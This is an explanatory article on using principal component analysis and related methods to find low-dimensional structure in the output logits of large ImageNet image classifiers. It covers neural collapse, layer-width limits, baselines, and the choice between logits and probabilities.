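# Low-dimensional structure in the output neurons of large image classifiers

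## Output neurons, logits and principal components

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Its last layer has one unit per class, called an output neuron, and a large classifier often has 1,000 of them. A photograph of a husky tends to raise the activity of the neurons for other dog breeds as well as its own. A few such shared patterns may account for much of the activity in the whole layer. Researchers extract these patterns to learn how many separate quantities the output layer carries, which classes the network represents similarly, and whether the activity looks different when the answer is wrong. There is fair published evidence about the whole layer and about single classes, but little that compares right and wrong answers.

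### From image to answer

A classifier passes the pixel values of an image through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The layer just before the output produces the penultimate features, a list h that typically contains several hundred to a few thousand numbers. For each class, the output layer multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant to get the class's logit.

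Suppose a small network has three penultimate features with activities 2, 1 and 3, and the dog neuron has weights 1, 0.5 and −0.5 and a constant of 0.2. The dog logit is then 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.2. Every other output neuron uses the same three features with its own weights. The logits for all classes are z = Wh + b, where h holds the feature activities, each row of W holds the weights of one class, and b holds the constants.

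Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that is normally 1. Logits of 5 for dog, 4 for wolf and 0 for car then become probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. Adding the same amount to all three logits leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

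Training pushes the probability of the labelled class towards 1, but the small probabilities left for other classes still carry information. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (Lu, 2015) gives a hypothetical example of a dog picture with outputs of 0.9 for dog, 0.1 for cat, one millionth for cow and one billionth for car. Cow and car are both very unlikely, but cow is a thousand times more probable than car. Raising the softmax temperature from 1 to 3 changes dog and cat to about 0.66 and 0.32 and increases the tiny values too. Logits show these differences without this adjustment, which is one reason to analyse them instead of the probabilities.

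The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the highest probability. The answer counts as correct if it matches the image's label.

### ImageNet-1k

The usual source of images and labels is ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class collection behind a yearly recognition contest that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they built it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (exactly 50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers do not release the test labels, so researchers who need to know which answers are right normally use the validation images. With 50 of these per class, a classifier that is 80% accurate gives an average of only ten wrong answers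 per class.

No class in the list is a subcategory of another, so there is no general "dog" neuron; 120 separate classes represent breeds of dog. Some output neurons have many closely related neurons in the layer, and others have few.

Each image has one label. Paid online workers voted on whether a candidate picture showed the object, and when Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors. The labelled object is therefore almost always in the picture, but other objects may be there too. According to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which used the 2010 version, ImageNet pictures often contain several of the listed objects, and even a person would have trouble getting close to a perfect score. If a picture labelled "monitor" also shows a desk, the answer "desk" counts as an error. The contest eased this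 problem by accepting a list of classes for each image and scoring the best match. When only one answer per image is allowed, some of the "incorrect" images are ones where the classifier named something that is in the picture.

### Why researchers decompose activity

In the inner layers of a network, a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces how this discovery led the field away from reading neurons one at a time. A common alternative is to run many unlabelled inputs through the network, record the neurons' activities, and look for patterns across them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks sometimes encode a recognisable concept as a direction across many neurons, or as a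 curved surface of few dimensions.

This argument applies less well to output neurons than to penultimate features, because the training labels fix what each output neuron stands for. The main reason to decompose the output layer is redundancy. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, illustrates redundancy with a ball on a spring, filmed by three cameras from odd angles. Each camera records two coordinates, which makes six numbers per moment, but the ball moves along one line, so one number would be enough. The activations of the 120 dog-breed neurons could likewise depend on a much smaller set of visual properties, such as size, coat and ear shape, but this has to be measured.

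### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis starts with a table that has one row per image and one column per output neuron. For the ImageNet validation set, the table has 50,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The analyst first centres the table by subtracting each column's mean, so each entry shows how far a neuron's activity is from its average. Without this step, the first principal component would largely reflect the average activity rather than the variation between images.

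The next step is to measure how the columns vary together. The covariance of two neurons is the average, over all images, of the product of their centred activities. It is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero if they have no linear relation. With Z for the centred table and n for the number of images, the matrix C = ZᵀZ / n holds the covariances of all pairs, and its diagonal holds each neuron's variance. (Software often divides by n − 1. This rescales every variance equally and leaves the shares alone.)

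Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the images' logits vary most. A direction v is a list of 1,000 numbers, one per neuron, whose squares add up to 1. The strength of v in an image is the sum of the image's centred logits, each multiplied by the matching entry of v. PCA first takes the direction whose strengths have the largest variance across images. Each later direction has the largest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

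Shlens derives that the directions that meet these conditions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. An eigenvector v is a direction that the matrix C stretches without turning, so Cv = λv. The stretching factor λ is called the eigenvalue and equals the variance of the images along v. Strengths along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. A component's explained variance is its share of the total variance. *Data Mining Methods for Omics and Knowledge of Crude Medicinal Plants*, a biology review, gives the explained variance of the first J components as the sum of their eigenvalues divided by the sum of all eigenvalues.

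Three output neurons are enough to show the calculation. Let their covariances be these:

| | dog | wolf | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| wolf | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the pattern (1, 1, 0) gives (7, 7, 0), which is seven times the original pattern, so the eigenvalue is 7. (Dividing the pattern by √2 gives it the required length of 1 without changing its direction or eigenvalue.) The patterns (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) come back unchanged, so each has an eigenvalue of 1. The total variance is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. A single component in which dog and wolf rise together accounts for 7/9 (78%) of the variance, compared with 4/9 (44%) for the dog neuron alone.

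The other two components each explain 11% of the variance. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span would explain the same amount, so PCA determines the plane but not the axes within it. Real data has a milder version of this problem when components have nearly equal eigenvalues, because a slightly different sample of images can rotate them into each other.

If an image's logits lie 2 above average for dog, 1 above average for wolf and at average for car, keeping only the largest component turns these deviations into 1.5, 1.5 and 0. This removes the difference between dog and wolf, which lies entirely in the component (1, −1, 0) and may decide the classifier's answer on this image. The loss is nevertheless small by mean squared error, the measure by which Shlens notes that PCA gives the best reduced description of a dataset. PCA assumes that large variance marks important structure,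 an assumption Shlens calls strong and sometimes incorrect. For a classifier, this assumption needs a separate check by ablation, which means removing a component and measuring how the predictions change.

In practice, a program can find the principal components without computing the covariance matrix. Singular value decomposition writes the centred table as a product of three matrices, Z = USVᵀ. *Singular Value Decomposition* (2026) shows that the columns of V, the right singular vectors, are the eigenvectors of ZᵀZ and therefore the principal components. S holds the singular values on its diagonal, and squaring a singular value and then dividing by n gives the variance along the matching component.

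The covariance matrix describes an ellipsoid whose longest axis is the first principal component. The first k components span the k-dimensional subspace that captures the most variance, a property that *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) includes in its account of PCA. Choosing k is harder. Several measures summarize the eigenvalues in one number, including the participation ratio, which gives an effective number of components.

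### Flat subspaces and curved surfaces

"Low-dimensional" can mean that the data lie close to a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane, or that they lie on a curved surface that a few coordinates describe. PCA measures how close the data lie to a flat subspace. Shlens illustrates the difference with a person riding a Ferris wheel. One angle determines the rider's position, but the positions form a circle, which does not fit on a line. PCA therefore returns two components, each with half the variance if the rider spends equal time at every point. It would also split the variance equally for points scattered evenly over a filled disc, so the eigenvalues alone are not enough to tell that a single variable determines the rider's position.

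Photographs of one car from every side might similarly trace a closed loop in a classifier's logit space, with the viewing angle as the only variable. If the loop twisted through many dimensions, PCA would need many components to cover it. The number of principal components can therefore be much larger than the number of underlying variables. One remedy Shlens mentions is to transform the data before the analysis, for instance by using polar coordinates for the wheel.

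PCA also requires its components to be perpendicular. Barez and colleagues object that the properties a network encodes often correlate or overlap, and they cite benchmarks in which PCA did worse than most other methods at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour. Independent component analysis drops the requirement and looks for patterns whose strengths are statistically independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Sharkey and colleagues add that PCA cannot return more directions than there are neurons, whereas a layer may encode more concepts than it has neurons. These objections come largely from work on the inner layers of language models, and they apply more readily to the penultimate features than to a description of how 1,000 named output neurons vary together.

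### Three questions about components

The phrase "components of the output" can refer to three different calculations. Each uses a different table, and the number of components found by one is not an estimate of the number found by another.

| Question | Rows of the table | Columns of the table |
|---|---|---|
| How does the whole output layer vary over all images? | images of every class | logits of all classes |
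| How does the whole output layer vary within one class? | images of that class | logits of all classes |
| What makes up the activity of one output neuron? | usually images of that neuron's class | weighted penultimate features of that neuron |

Lu applied PCA to all 1,000 output neurons of GoogLeNet over the full ImageNet training set. This mixes variation within classes with variation between classes. If every class has the same number of images, the covariance matrix over all images is the average of the covariance matrices within the classes plus the covariance matrix of the class means. The covariance of 3 between dog and wolf in the example could come entirely from the class means, with animal pictures raising both neurons and vehicle pictures lowering both. The two neurons might then not covary at all among dog pictures alone.

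An analysis within one class centres the data on that class's own averages, which removes the differences between class means. The remaining variation is how one tabby cat picture, for example, differs from another across all 1,000 neurons. This variation can be small in a well-trained network because of a tendency called neural collapse. The number of images also limits the number of components, so 50 images yield at most 49 after centring.

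A logit is a single number per image, so one output neuron's logits contain no pattern across neurons for PCA to find. Class-wise neural PCA instead analyses the terms that add up to the logit. For the dog neuron in the small network above, these were 2, 0.5 and −1.5. Another dog picture might give 1, 1 and −0.2. The method collects these terms for many images of the class, with one column per penultimate feature, and finds groups of terms that vary together. It does not use the wolf and car neurons. Each component adds its strength, multiplied by the sum of its entries, to the logit. A component whose positive and negative entries cancel can therefore vary a great deal from image to image while barely changing the logit.

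## How much structure the network's design and training already impose

The size of the penultimate layer limits how many components the logits can have, and training pushes the classes toward a particular arrangement. If 50 components explain most of the variance in a set of logits, an analyst can conclude little from that number without knowing what these two influences would produce if the images had no special structure.

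### The limit from layer width

Centring the logits z = Wh + b removes the constants b and leaves W(h − h̄), where h̄ is the average feature vector. W has one column for each of the d penultimate features, so every image's centred logits are a weighted sum of the same d columns. With K classes, the centred logits span at most min(d, K) directions, however many images the analyst records. Every other direction has an eigenvalue of zero. For example, in a network with two features and three classes, the logits of all images lie on one plane.

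ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, has 512 penultimate features. With 1,000 classes, at least 488 of the 1,000 directions in its logit space must be empty, meaning the logits don't vary along them. The small vision transformer ViT-S has 384 features and at least 616 empty directions. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so its width doesn't force any directions to be empty. Each empty direction gives a weighted sum of logits that has the same value for every image. *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories* (2022) links redundancy in the final layer to the ability to predict one logit from others.

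A wide layer removes the limit, but the variance may still be spread very unevenly. *The Local Dimension of Deep Manifold* (2017) estimated the dimension of the activity around images of Persian cats, container ships and volcanoes in an ImageNet network with 4,096 penultimate features. The estimate for the output layer was exactly 1,000 for all three classes. A few components could still account for nearly all the variance in such a layer, because a dimension count can include directions that have hardly any variance.

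Directions that are empty in theory can still have small non-zero values in the computer's arithmetic. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, found many small but non-zero singular values in final-layer features, so the features were only nearly rank-deficient. Analysts therefore usually count the directions needed to reach a chosen share of the variance. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) does this for the output layer's input features and its logits. It divides each count by its maximum, the total number of features or logits, so that layers of different sizes can be compared. A drop from features to logits would suggest that directions are lost in the output layer. With ViT-S and 1,000 classes, however, part of any drop comes from the layer sizes, because the 384 features limit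 the scaled count for the logits to 0.384 even if the network uses all of them.

### A shift shared by all logits

One direction, which has the same entry for every output neuron, has no effect on the classifier's answer or probabilities. Removing the component along it shifts all the logits of an image by the same amount, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

The equal-shift direction can nevertheless carry a lot of variance. Suppose each of 1,000 logits has a variance of 4, and the average logit of an image has a standard deviation of 0.5 across images. The variance along the equal-shift direction is then 1,000 × 0.25 = 250 out of a total of 4,000, or 6.25%, which is more than 60 times the average for a component. In real data, PCA may also blend this direction with others, which makes it harder to recognise. Subtracting each image's mean logit from all of its logits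 removes the shift and leaves at most 999 directions.

Some networks can be expected to have a small shift because of how they are trained. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, penalises a low probability for the labelled class. Its gradient with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability, and these differences sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent on this loss therefore leaves the sum of all the classes' weight vectors unchanged, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks that sum over time. This argument fails for optimisers such as Adam that rescale the step for each weight separately, so measuring the shift is safer than assuming it is small.

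### Neural collapse and the flat spectrum

Training also affects how the classes lie relative to each other. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of network on seven image collections and kept going long after the networks had learned to classify practically every training image correctly. They observed four changes, which they named neural collapse:

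1. The features of images from the same class gather at the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the mean of all classes, become equally long and equally far apart.
3. The weights of each output neuron line up with the mean of its class, up to a common scale.
4. The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

With three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle, and with four they form a regular tetrahedron. The general shape is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(K − 1), which is −1/3 for four classes and about −0.001 for 1,000.

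The consequences for the logits follow from the first three changes. Once collapse is complete, all images of a class have the same logits. Because the weights are proportional to the class means, each centred logit is proportional to the cosine between two means. If the correct class has a centred logit of s, every other class has −s/(K − 1). With four classes and s = 3, the logits are 3 for the correct class and −1 for each of the others. Averaging over equally many images of each class gives this covariance matrix:

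| | dog | wolf | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| wolf | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| car | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| bus | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1, 0, 0) gives (4, −4, 0, 0), so this pattern has an eigenvalue of 4, as does any other pattern whose entries add up to zero. The equal-shift pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 0. There are three perpendicular patterns whose entries add up to zero, each with a third of the variance.

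With K classes, complete collapse gives K − 1 equal eigenvalues. Papyan and colleagues state the matching result for the class means, which have exactly K − 1 equal non-zero singular values. With 1,000 classes, each component explains about 0.1% of the variance, so the first ten explain 1% and it takes 900 to reach 90%. Because the spectrum is flat, PCA has no preferred axes among these components.

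Neural collapse reduces the dimension of the features, but the common description of it as dimension reduction can mislead readers about the logits. *Position* (2025), a paper on simplified linear networks, informally derives that features shrink to about as many dimensions as there are classes. For ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, that is a drop from 512 dimensions to about ten. For 1,000 classes, the same process leaves the logits spread over 999 directions, the most they can have once we ignore the direction that adds the same amount to every logit.

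Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, explain why training might favour this arrangement. They treat the features of each training image as free variables that the optimiser can set to any value. For cross-entropy with weight decay, they prove that the simplex arrangements are the only global minima and that every other stationary point has a downhill direction. Their model uses the labels but not the pictures, so it has no information that a husky looks more like a wolf than like a bus, and the best solution separates every pair of classes equally. A real network computes its features from pixels, and similar pictures tend to produce similar features unless training separates them.

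*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies models of this type with several layers and finds that depth can favour solutions of lower rank than the simplex. It measures rank by effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the singular values scaled to sum to 1. In one comparison, nearly collapsed logits have an effective rank of 8.9, close to the K − 1 = 9 expected for ten classes, while a low-rank alternative has 4.3. Depth and regularisation can therefore restrict logits to few directions even if no two classes look alike. The experiments use simplified models and small image datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), so the size of this effect with 1,000 classes is unknown.

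### Fewer features than classes

A simplex with K corners needs K − 1 dimensions, so ResNet-18 and ViT-S have too few features to form one for 1,000 classes. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) examines this case with a network that has two penultimate features, trained on either three or all ten of the handwritten digits in MNIST. In two dimensions, three class means can all be equally far from each other, but ten cannot. The paper's hypothesis is that the class means then spread as evenly as possible over a hypersphere, which in two dimensions is a circle.

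Theory supports versions of this idea. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) identifies the arrangement as a Grassmannian frame, which keeps the largest overlap between any two vectors as small as possible and exists for any number of classes and features. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023), Jiang, Qu and colleagues describe it as maximising the smallest margin by which a class beats the rest. They prove this under technical conditions on the numbers of features and classes, and also report experiments on practical networks.

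This crowding creates correlations between unrelated classes. If ten class means are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours are 36° apart. The logit of a neighbouring class is then 81% (cos 36°) of the logit of the correct class, even if the two digits look nothing alike. The spectrum has two components, each with half the variance.

The effect is much weaker at ImageNet scale. If 1,000 class vectors of equal length share their variance evenly over 512 directions, the cosines between them have a root-mean-square size of about 0.03, compared with about 0.04 for 384 directions. The logits of a ResNet-18 would then have 512 equal components, each with about 0.2% of the variance. A narrow layer can therefore explain why the total number of components is low, but not why a handful of them would dominate.

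### How far large networks collapse

Papyan and colleagues included ImageNet in their experiments, and the within-class variation fell there too. However, their training was unusual in that they used 600 images per class and 300 epochs (passes over the training set), and left out data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that normally makes training images harder to memorise. Their ResNet-152 ended with a test accuracy of 64.45%, slightly below the 65.41% it had when it first fitted the training set. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained the smaller ResNet-50 with augmentation and reached 79%. The networks that analysts download are usually closer to this ResNet-50.

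*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet that partly match neural collapse. The weight vectors of the output neurons have nearly equal lengths, as neural collapse predicts. Complete collapse would also reduce the spread of features within every class to zero, so easy and hard classes would not differ. Instead, the gap in spread between the third of classes with the highest accuracy and the third with the lowest widened steadily during ordinary training.

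Results from smaller tasks also suggest that ordinary training often stops before collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked within-class variation in a ResNet-50 on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of training steps. Both tasks have far fewer classes than ImageNet, so the result is only weak evidence about ImageNet classifiers.

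Papers disagree about whether the choice of optimiser matters. Zhu and colleagues report that practical networks always converged to the simplex under a range of optimisers, but a newer paper is titled *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026). The training method can change the number of components in the features, so two networks with the same design can have quite different spectra. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) counts the principal components needed for 99% of the variance, on tasks that include ImageNet-1k. It finds fewer in networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

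A network that has collapsed on its training images may not show the same collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Variation within classes is therefore likely to be greater on the ImageNet validation set than on the training images.

### Related classes and dominant components

If some classes resemble each other more than others do, the eigenvalues are no longer equal. In the four-class example, a dog picture had logits of 3 for dog and −1 for wolf, car and bus. If it instead has 3 for dog, 1 for wolf and −2 for both vehicles, and the other classes follow the same scheme, the network still gives the correct answer every time, but the eigenvalues change from 4, 4 and 4 to 16, 1 and 1. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from vehicles, now accounts for 89% of the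 variance.

With 1,000 classes, a much weaker resemblance is enough to produce a dominant component. For example, a collapsed network might give the correct class a centred logit of 10 and all others a logit close to 0. If we split the classes into two groups of 500, add 1 to every logit in the image's own group and subtract 1 from every logit in the other group, the group pattern accounts for about 91% of the total variance. Its share is this large because the shift, though small, affects all 1,000 logits, while only one logit is large. Removing the group component leaves every answer unchanged, because the correct class is still about 10 ahead of the others in its group. A network can therefore be close to collapse and still have a dominant component that matters little for its answers.

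ImageNet's classes are naturally grouped because they come from WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories and subcategories. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) notes that 95% of the images belong to two of the seven top-level categories, artifacts and animals, in a 55 to 45 split. Networks also learn features that serve whole groups of classes. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found neurons that responded mainly to one group, such as birds or insects, often because of shared shapes, poses or backgrounds. An output neuron that relies on such a feature will rise and fall with the output neurons of related classes.

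Malashin and colleagues measured how early in training networks learn these divisions. They sorted the classes into 522 artifacts, 398 animals and 80 others, and also into random groups of the same sizes. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy after 6 epochs on the real groups and after 64 on the random ones. Its final accuracy was 97.7% on the real groups and 87.6% on the random ones. It named the wrong class for 21% of images, which implies that about one in nine of its errors put the image in the wrong real group, compared with about six in ten for the random groups.

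The correlation between class distances in the network's features and in WordNet rose quickly over the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the top layers midway through training, and then declined. Neural collapse would produce such a decline, because it makes the classes equally spaced, which erases any hierarchy. However, the feature distances come from a nonlinear ten-dimensional embedding, so the 0.6 cannot be converted into a share of variance.

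*From Logits to Hierarchies* (2024) applied hierarchical clustering to the logits of a pretrained ImageNet classifier that had never received information about the hierarchy. The resulting tree recovered much of the division between artifacts and organisms, and one branch contained 58 of the 60 bird classes. Some placements differed from WordNet. For example, the tree grouped the bustard with the game birds, while WordNet lists it as a wading bird. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) found a similar arrangement in Inception-v1, the type of network Lu analysed, by correlating the losses of different images. When the images were sorted by WordNet category, the correlations formed nested blocks. This is indirect evidence about the logits, since the loss of an image depends on the probability of one class.

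Given these studies, class similarity is a likely source of dominant components, but incomplete collapse can also produce them. The analyst can separate the two by running PCA first on the 1,000 class means alone and then on each image's deviation from its class mean.

### Baselines

Three comparisons show how much of a measured spectrum needs an explanation. The simplest is with the ideal flat spectrum, which requires no images and has min(d, K − 1) equal components once the equal shift is removed.

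| Network, 1,000 classes | Penultimate features | Equal components | Variance in the first ten | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 384 | 384 | 2.6% | 346 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 512 | 2.0% | 461 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 999 | 1.0% | 900 |

Real eigenvalues would differ slightly from these even in a perfectly flat case, because a finite sample of images adds noise.

Another baseline is to shuffle each neuron's logits across images at random, independently of the other neurons. Every neuron keeps its mean and variance, but the covariances between neurons drop to about zero. In the earlier dog, wolf and car example, the largest component would fall from 78% of the variance to about 44%, the share of the neuron with the largest variance. The difference of 34 percentage points is due to neurons varying together. Shuffling the images while keeping each image's logits together would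 change nothing, since PCA ignores the order of the images.

Shuffling the logits of a narrow network destroys the exact relations between them, so the shuffled outputs of a ResNet-18 can fill all 1,000 directions when the real ones can fill at most 512. Shuffling the penultimate features instead, and then computing the logits with the original weights, keeps this limit and any similarity between the weight vectors of related classes.

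An untrained copy of the network shows what its architecture alone does to the images. *Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks* (Huang, 2018) studied fully connected networks with random weights and weakly correlated inputs. Dimension, measured by the participation ratio, fell from layer to layer at every width tested. These networks were not image classifiers, but the result shows that a low number of components can arise without training.

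Training can change the number further. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effective rank of features fell sharply after a short initial phase, in fully connected networks on MNIST and in ResNets on CIFAR-10. In the largest fully connected network, it fell by a factor of up to 300. This measure also depends on the size of the network's weights, so the factor does not apply directly to the covariance of logits.

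The untrained copy should process the same images, prepared in the same way, and testing several random initialisations will show how much the result depends on chance. If a trained ResNet-18 needs 50 components to explain 90% of the variance and its untrained copies need about 10, then training has increased the number about fivefold, even though 50 is far below the 461 that a flat spectrum would require.

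## Recording the outputs and decomposing all classes together

To decompose the whole output layer, an analyst chooses a set of images, records the network's response to each one, and applies a method such as PCA to the resulting table. Each step allows several reasonable choices, and these can change the result considerably. In an example below, the largest component of a four-class network's outputs accounts for 89% of the variance if the table holds logits, but 34% if it holds probabilities.

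### Images

The ImageNet training set has about 26 times as many images as the validation set, so eigenvalues estimated from it are less noisy. If the true spectrum were flat and the logits independent, sampling noise would spread the 1,000 measured eigenvalues between about 0.74 and 1.3 times their true value with the validation set, and about 0.94 and 1.06 times with the training set. However, the network's outputs on training images are likely to vary less within classes, as the previous section explained, and contain fewer errors. Validation images are therefore better for describing how a network handles new pictures and for studying its mistakes.

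The training classes differ in size, and the largest has almost 1.8 times as much influence on the covariance matrix as the smallest. Weighting the images so that every class counts equally removes this imbalance.

The network should run in evaluation mode, not training mode. During training, many networks randomly switch off some features, a technique called dropout, which adds variation unrelated to the images. Random cropping and flipping have a similar effect. The analyst can check the set-up by comparing the accuracy of the recorded outputs with the network's published accuracy.

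The logits of the validation set take up about 200 MB at four bytes per number, and those of the training set about 5 GB. PCA doesn't require storing the logits, because a program can process the images in batches and keep running sums of the logits and their pairwise products. Saving the penultimate features as well makes class-wise neural PCA possible later.

### Logits or probabilities

The previous section described a four-class network that responds to a picture of a dog with logits of 3 for dog, 1 for wolf and −2 for car and bus. The other classes follow the same scheme. A more confident network might have logits three times as large. The table shows five ways to record its response to the dog picture. The last column gives the share of the variance explained by the pattern that separates animals from vehicles, calculated over one picture of each class.

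| Output | dog | wolf | car | bus | Animal–vehicle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 9 | 3 | −6 | −6 | 89% |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 | 34% |
| Softmax, T = 3 | 0.870 | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 46% |
| Softmax, T = 10 | 0.501 | 0.275 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 75% |
| Normalised logits | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 89% |

With ordinary softmax, the dog neuron has almost all the probability. Wolf is still thousands of times more probable than car, but both values are so close to zero that the difference adds almost nothing to the variance. PCA then finds three components of nearly equal size, as it would under complete neural collapse. An analyst with only these probabilities might wrongly conclude that the network treats all four classes as equally different.

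Raising the temperature gradually restores the structure. At high temperatures, softmax is almost linear in the logits, so the share approaches 89%, though it is still only 85% at a temperature of 30. The effect depends on the size of the logits, so no single temperature is right for every network.

Lu used another remedy, called normalised logits. For each image, the formula subtracts the lowest logit from all the logits and divides the results by their sum:

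xᵢ = (zᵢ − minₖ zₖ) / Σⱼ (zⱼ − minₖ zₖ)

In the example, subtracting −6 gives 15, 9, 0 and 0, and dividing by their sum of 24 gives 0.625, 0.375, 0 and 0. Like probabilities, the values are never negative and add up to 1, but the formula does not shrink small differences exponentially. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the result.

The share matches that of the logits here only because the divisor is 24 for all four pictures. In real data the divisor varies, and dividing by it removes the overall size of an image's logits. If one image's logits are exactly twice another's, their normalised logits are identical, even though the network is more confident about the first. Normalised logits are therefore a poor choice for comparing right and wrong answers, where confidence may be part of the difference. The lowest of the 1,000 logits also affects every normalised value in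 the row.

Raw logits avoid these problems and are the best default. If only probabilities are available, taking their logarithms and subtracting each image's mean logarithm gives the logits minus their mean for that image. This works only if the file kept enough precision. Half-precision numbers, a common format for saving space, cannot represent positive values below about 0.00000006, so very small probabilities become zeros.

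### Centring and scaling

Besides centring each neuron's column, the analyst can subtract each image's mean logit from its row to remove the shared shift.

Some analysts also divide each column by its standard deviation, so that every neuron has the same variance. PCA then works on correlations instead of covariances. In the first section's example, dog and wolf had variances of 4 and a covariance of 3, while car had a variance of 1. Scaling turns the covariance into a correlation of 0.75. It reduces the largest component's share of the total variance from 78% to 58% and raises the car neuron's share from a ninth to a third.

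Scaling is essential if the columns have different units, such as height and weight. Logits all have the same unit, and a difference of 1 between two logits has the same effect on their relative probabilities whichever classes they belong to, so there is little reason to scale them unless the analyst wants to prevent a few highly variable neurons from dominating.

### What PCA, ICA and non-negative factorisation assume

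PCA is one of several methods that describe each image as a sum of patterns. They differ in what they require of the patterns. Suppose that one visual property, a dog's body shape, raises the logits for beagle and husky, and another, snow, raises those for husky and snowplough. With the neurons in the order beagle, husky, snowplough, the two patterns are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If their strengths vary independently with a variance of 1, the covariance matrix is this:

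| | beagle | husky | snowplough |
|---|---|---|---|
| beagle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| husky | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| snowplough | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The principal components are (1, 2, 1), with 75% of the variance, and (1, 0, −1), with 25%. The first combines dog shape and snow, and the second contrasts beagles with snowploughs. Neither matches a single visual property, because the original patterns overlap at the husky neuron and PCA components must be perpendicular. Together, though, they span the same plane as the original patterns. PCA can therefore correctly identify the subspace and the amount of variance in it even if the individual components mean nothing.

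*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that a hidden layer's principal components are the best possible concepts by its measure of how well a set of concepts accounts for the network's predictions. The proof holds only under conditions the paper describes as extremely stringent. The paper also describes the difficulty of interpreting the components as a major limitation, since PCA minimises reconstruction error whether or not the components are meaningful.

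Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for patterns whose strengths are independent. It usually starts from the principal components and divides the strengths along each one by their standard deviation, which is called whitening. The images then have the same variance in every direction, so variance can't be used to choose the axes. Instead, ICA rotates the axes until the strengths along them are as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

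This works because mixtures of independent quantities tend to look more Gaussian than the quantities themselves. Kurtosis is a common measure of this. For a centred quantity x, it is E(x⁴)/E(x²)² − 3, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a quantity that is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. A pattern that is absent from 90% of images and equally strong, positive or negative, in the rest has a kurtosis of 7. Mixing two such independent patterns in equal parts gives a kurtosis of 3.5. In the snow example, ICA would recover dog shape and snow if their strengths were independent and at most one of them was Gaussian. ICA cannot separate two Gaussian patterns because every rotation of them looks the same.

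ICA components have no natural order, and their signs and sizes are arbitrary. Whitening magnifies directions with very little variance, which may be mostly noise, so analysts usually discard the smallest principal components first. The number they keep affects every ICA component, whereas the first ten principal components don't depend on how many others the analyst computes.

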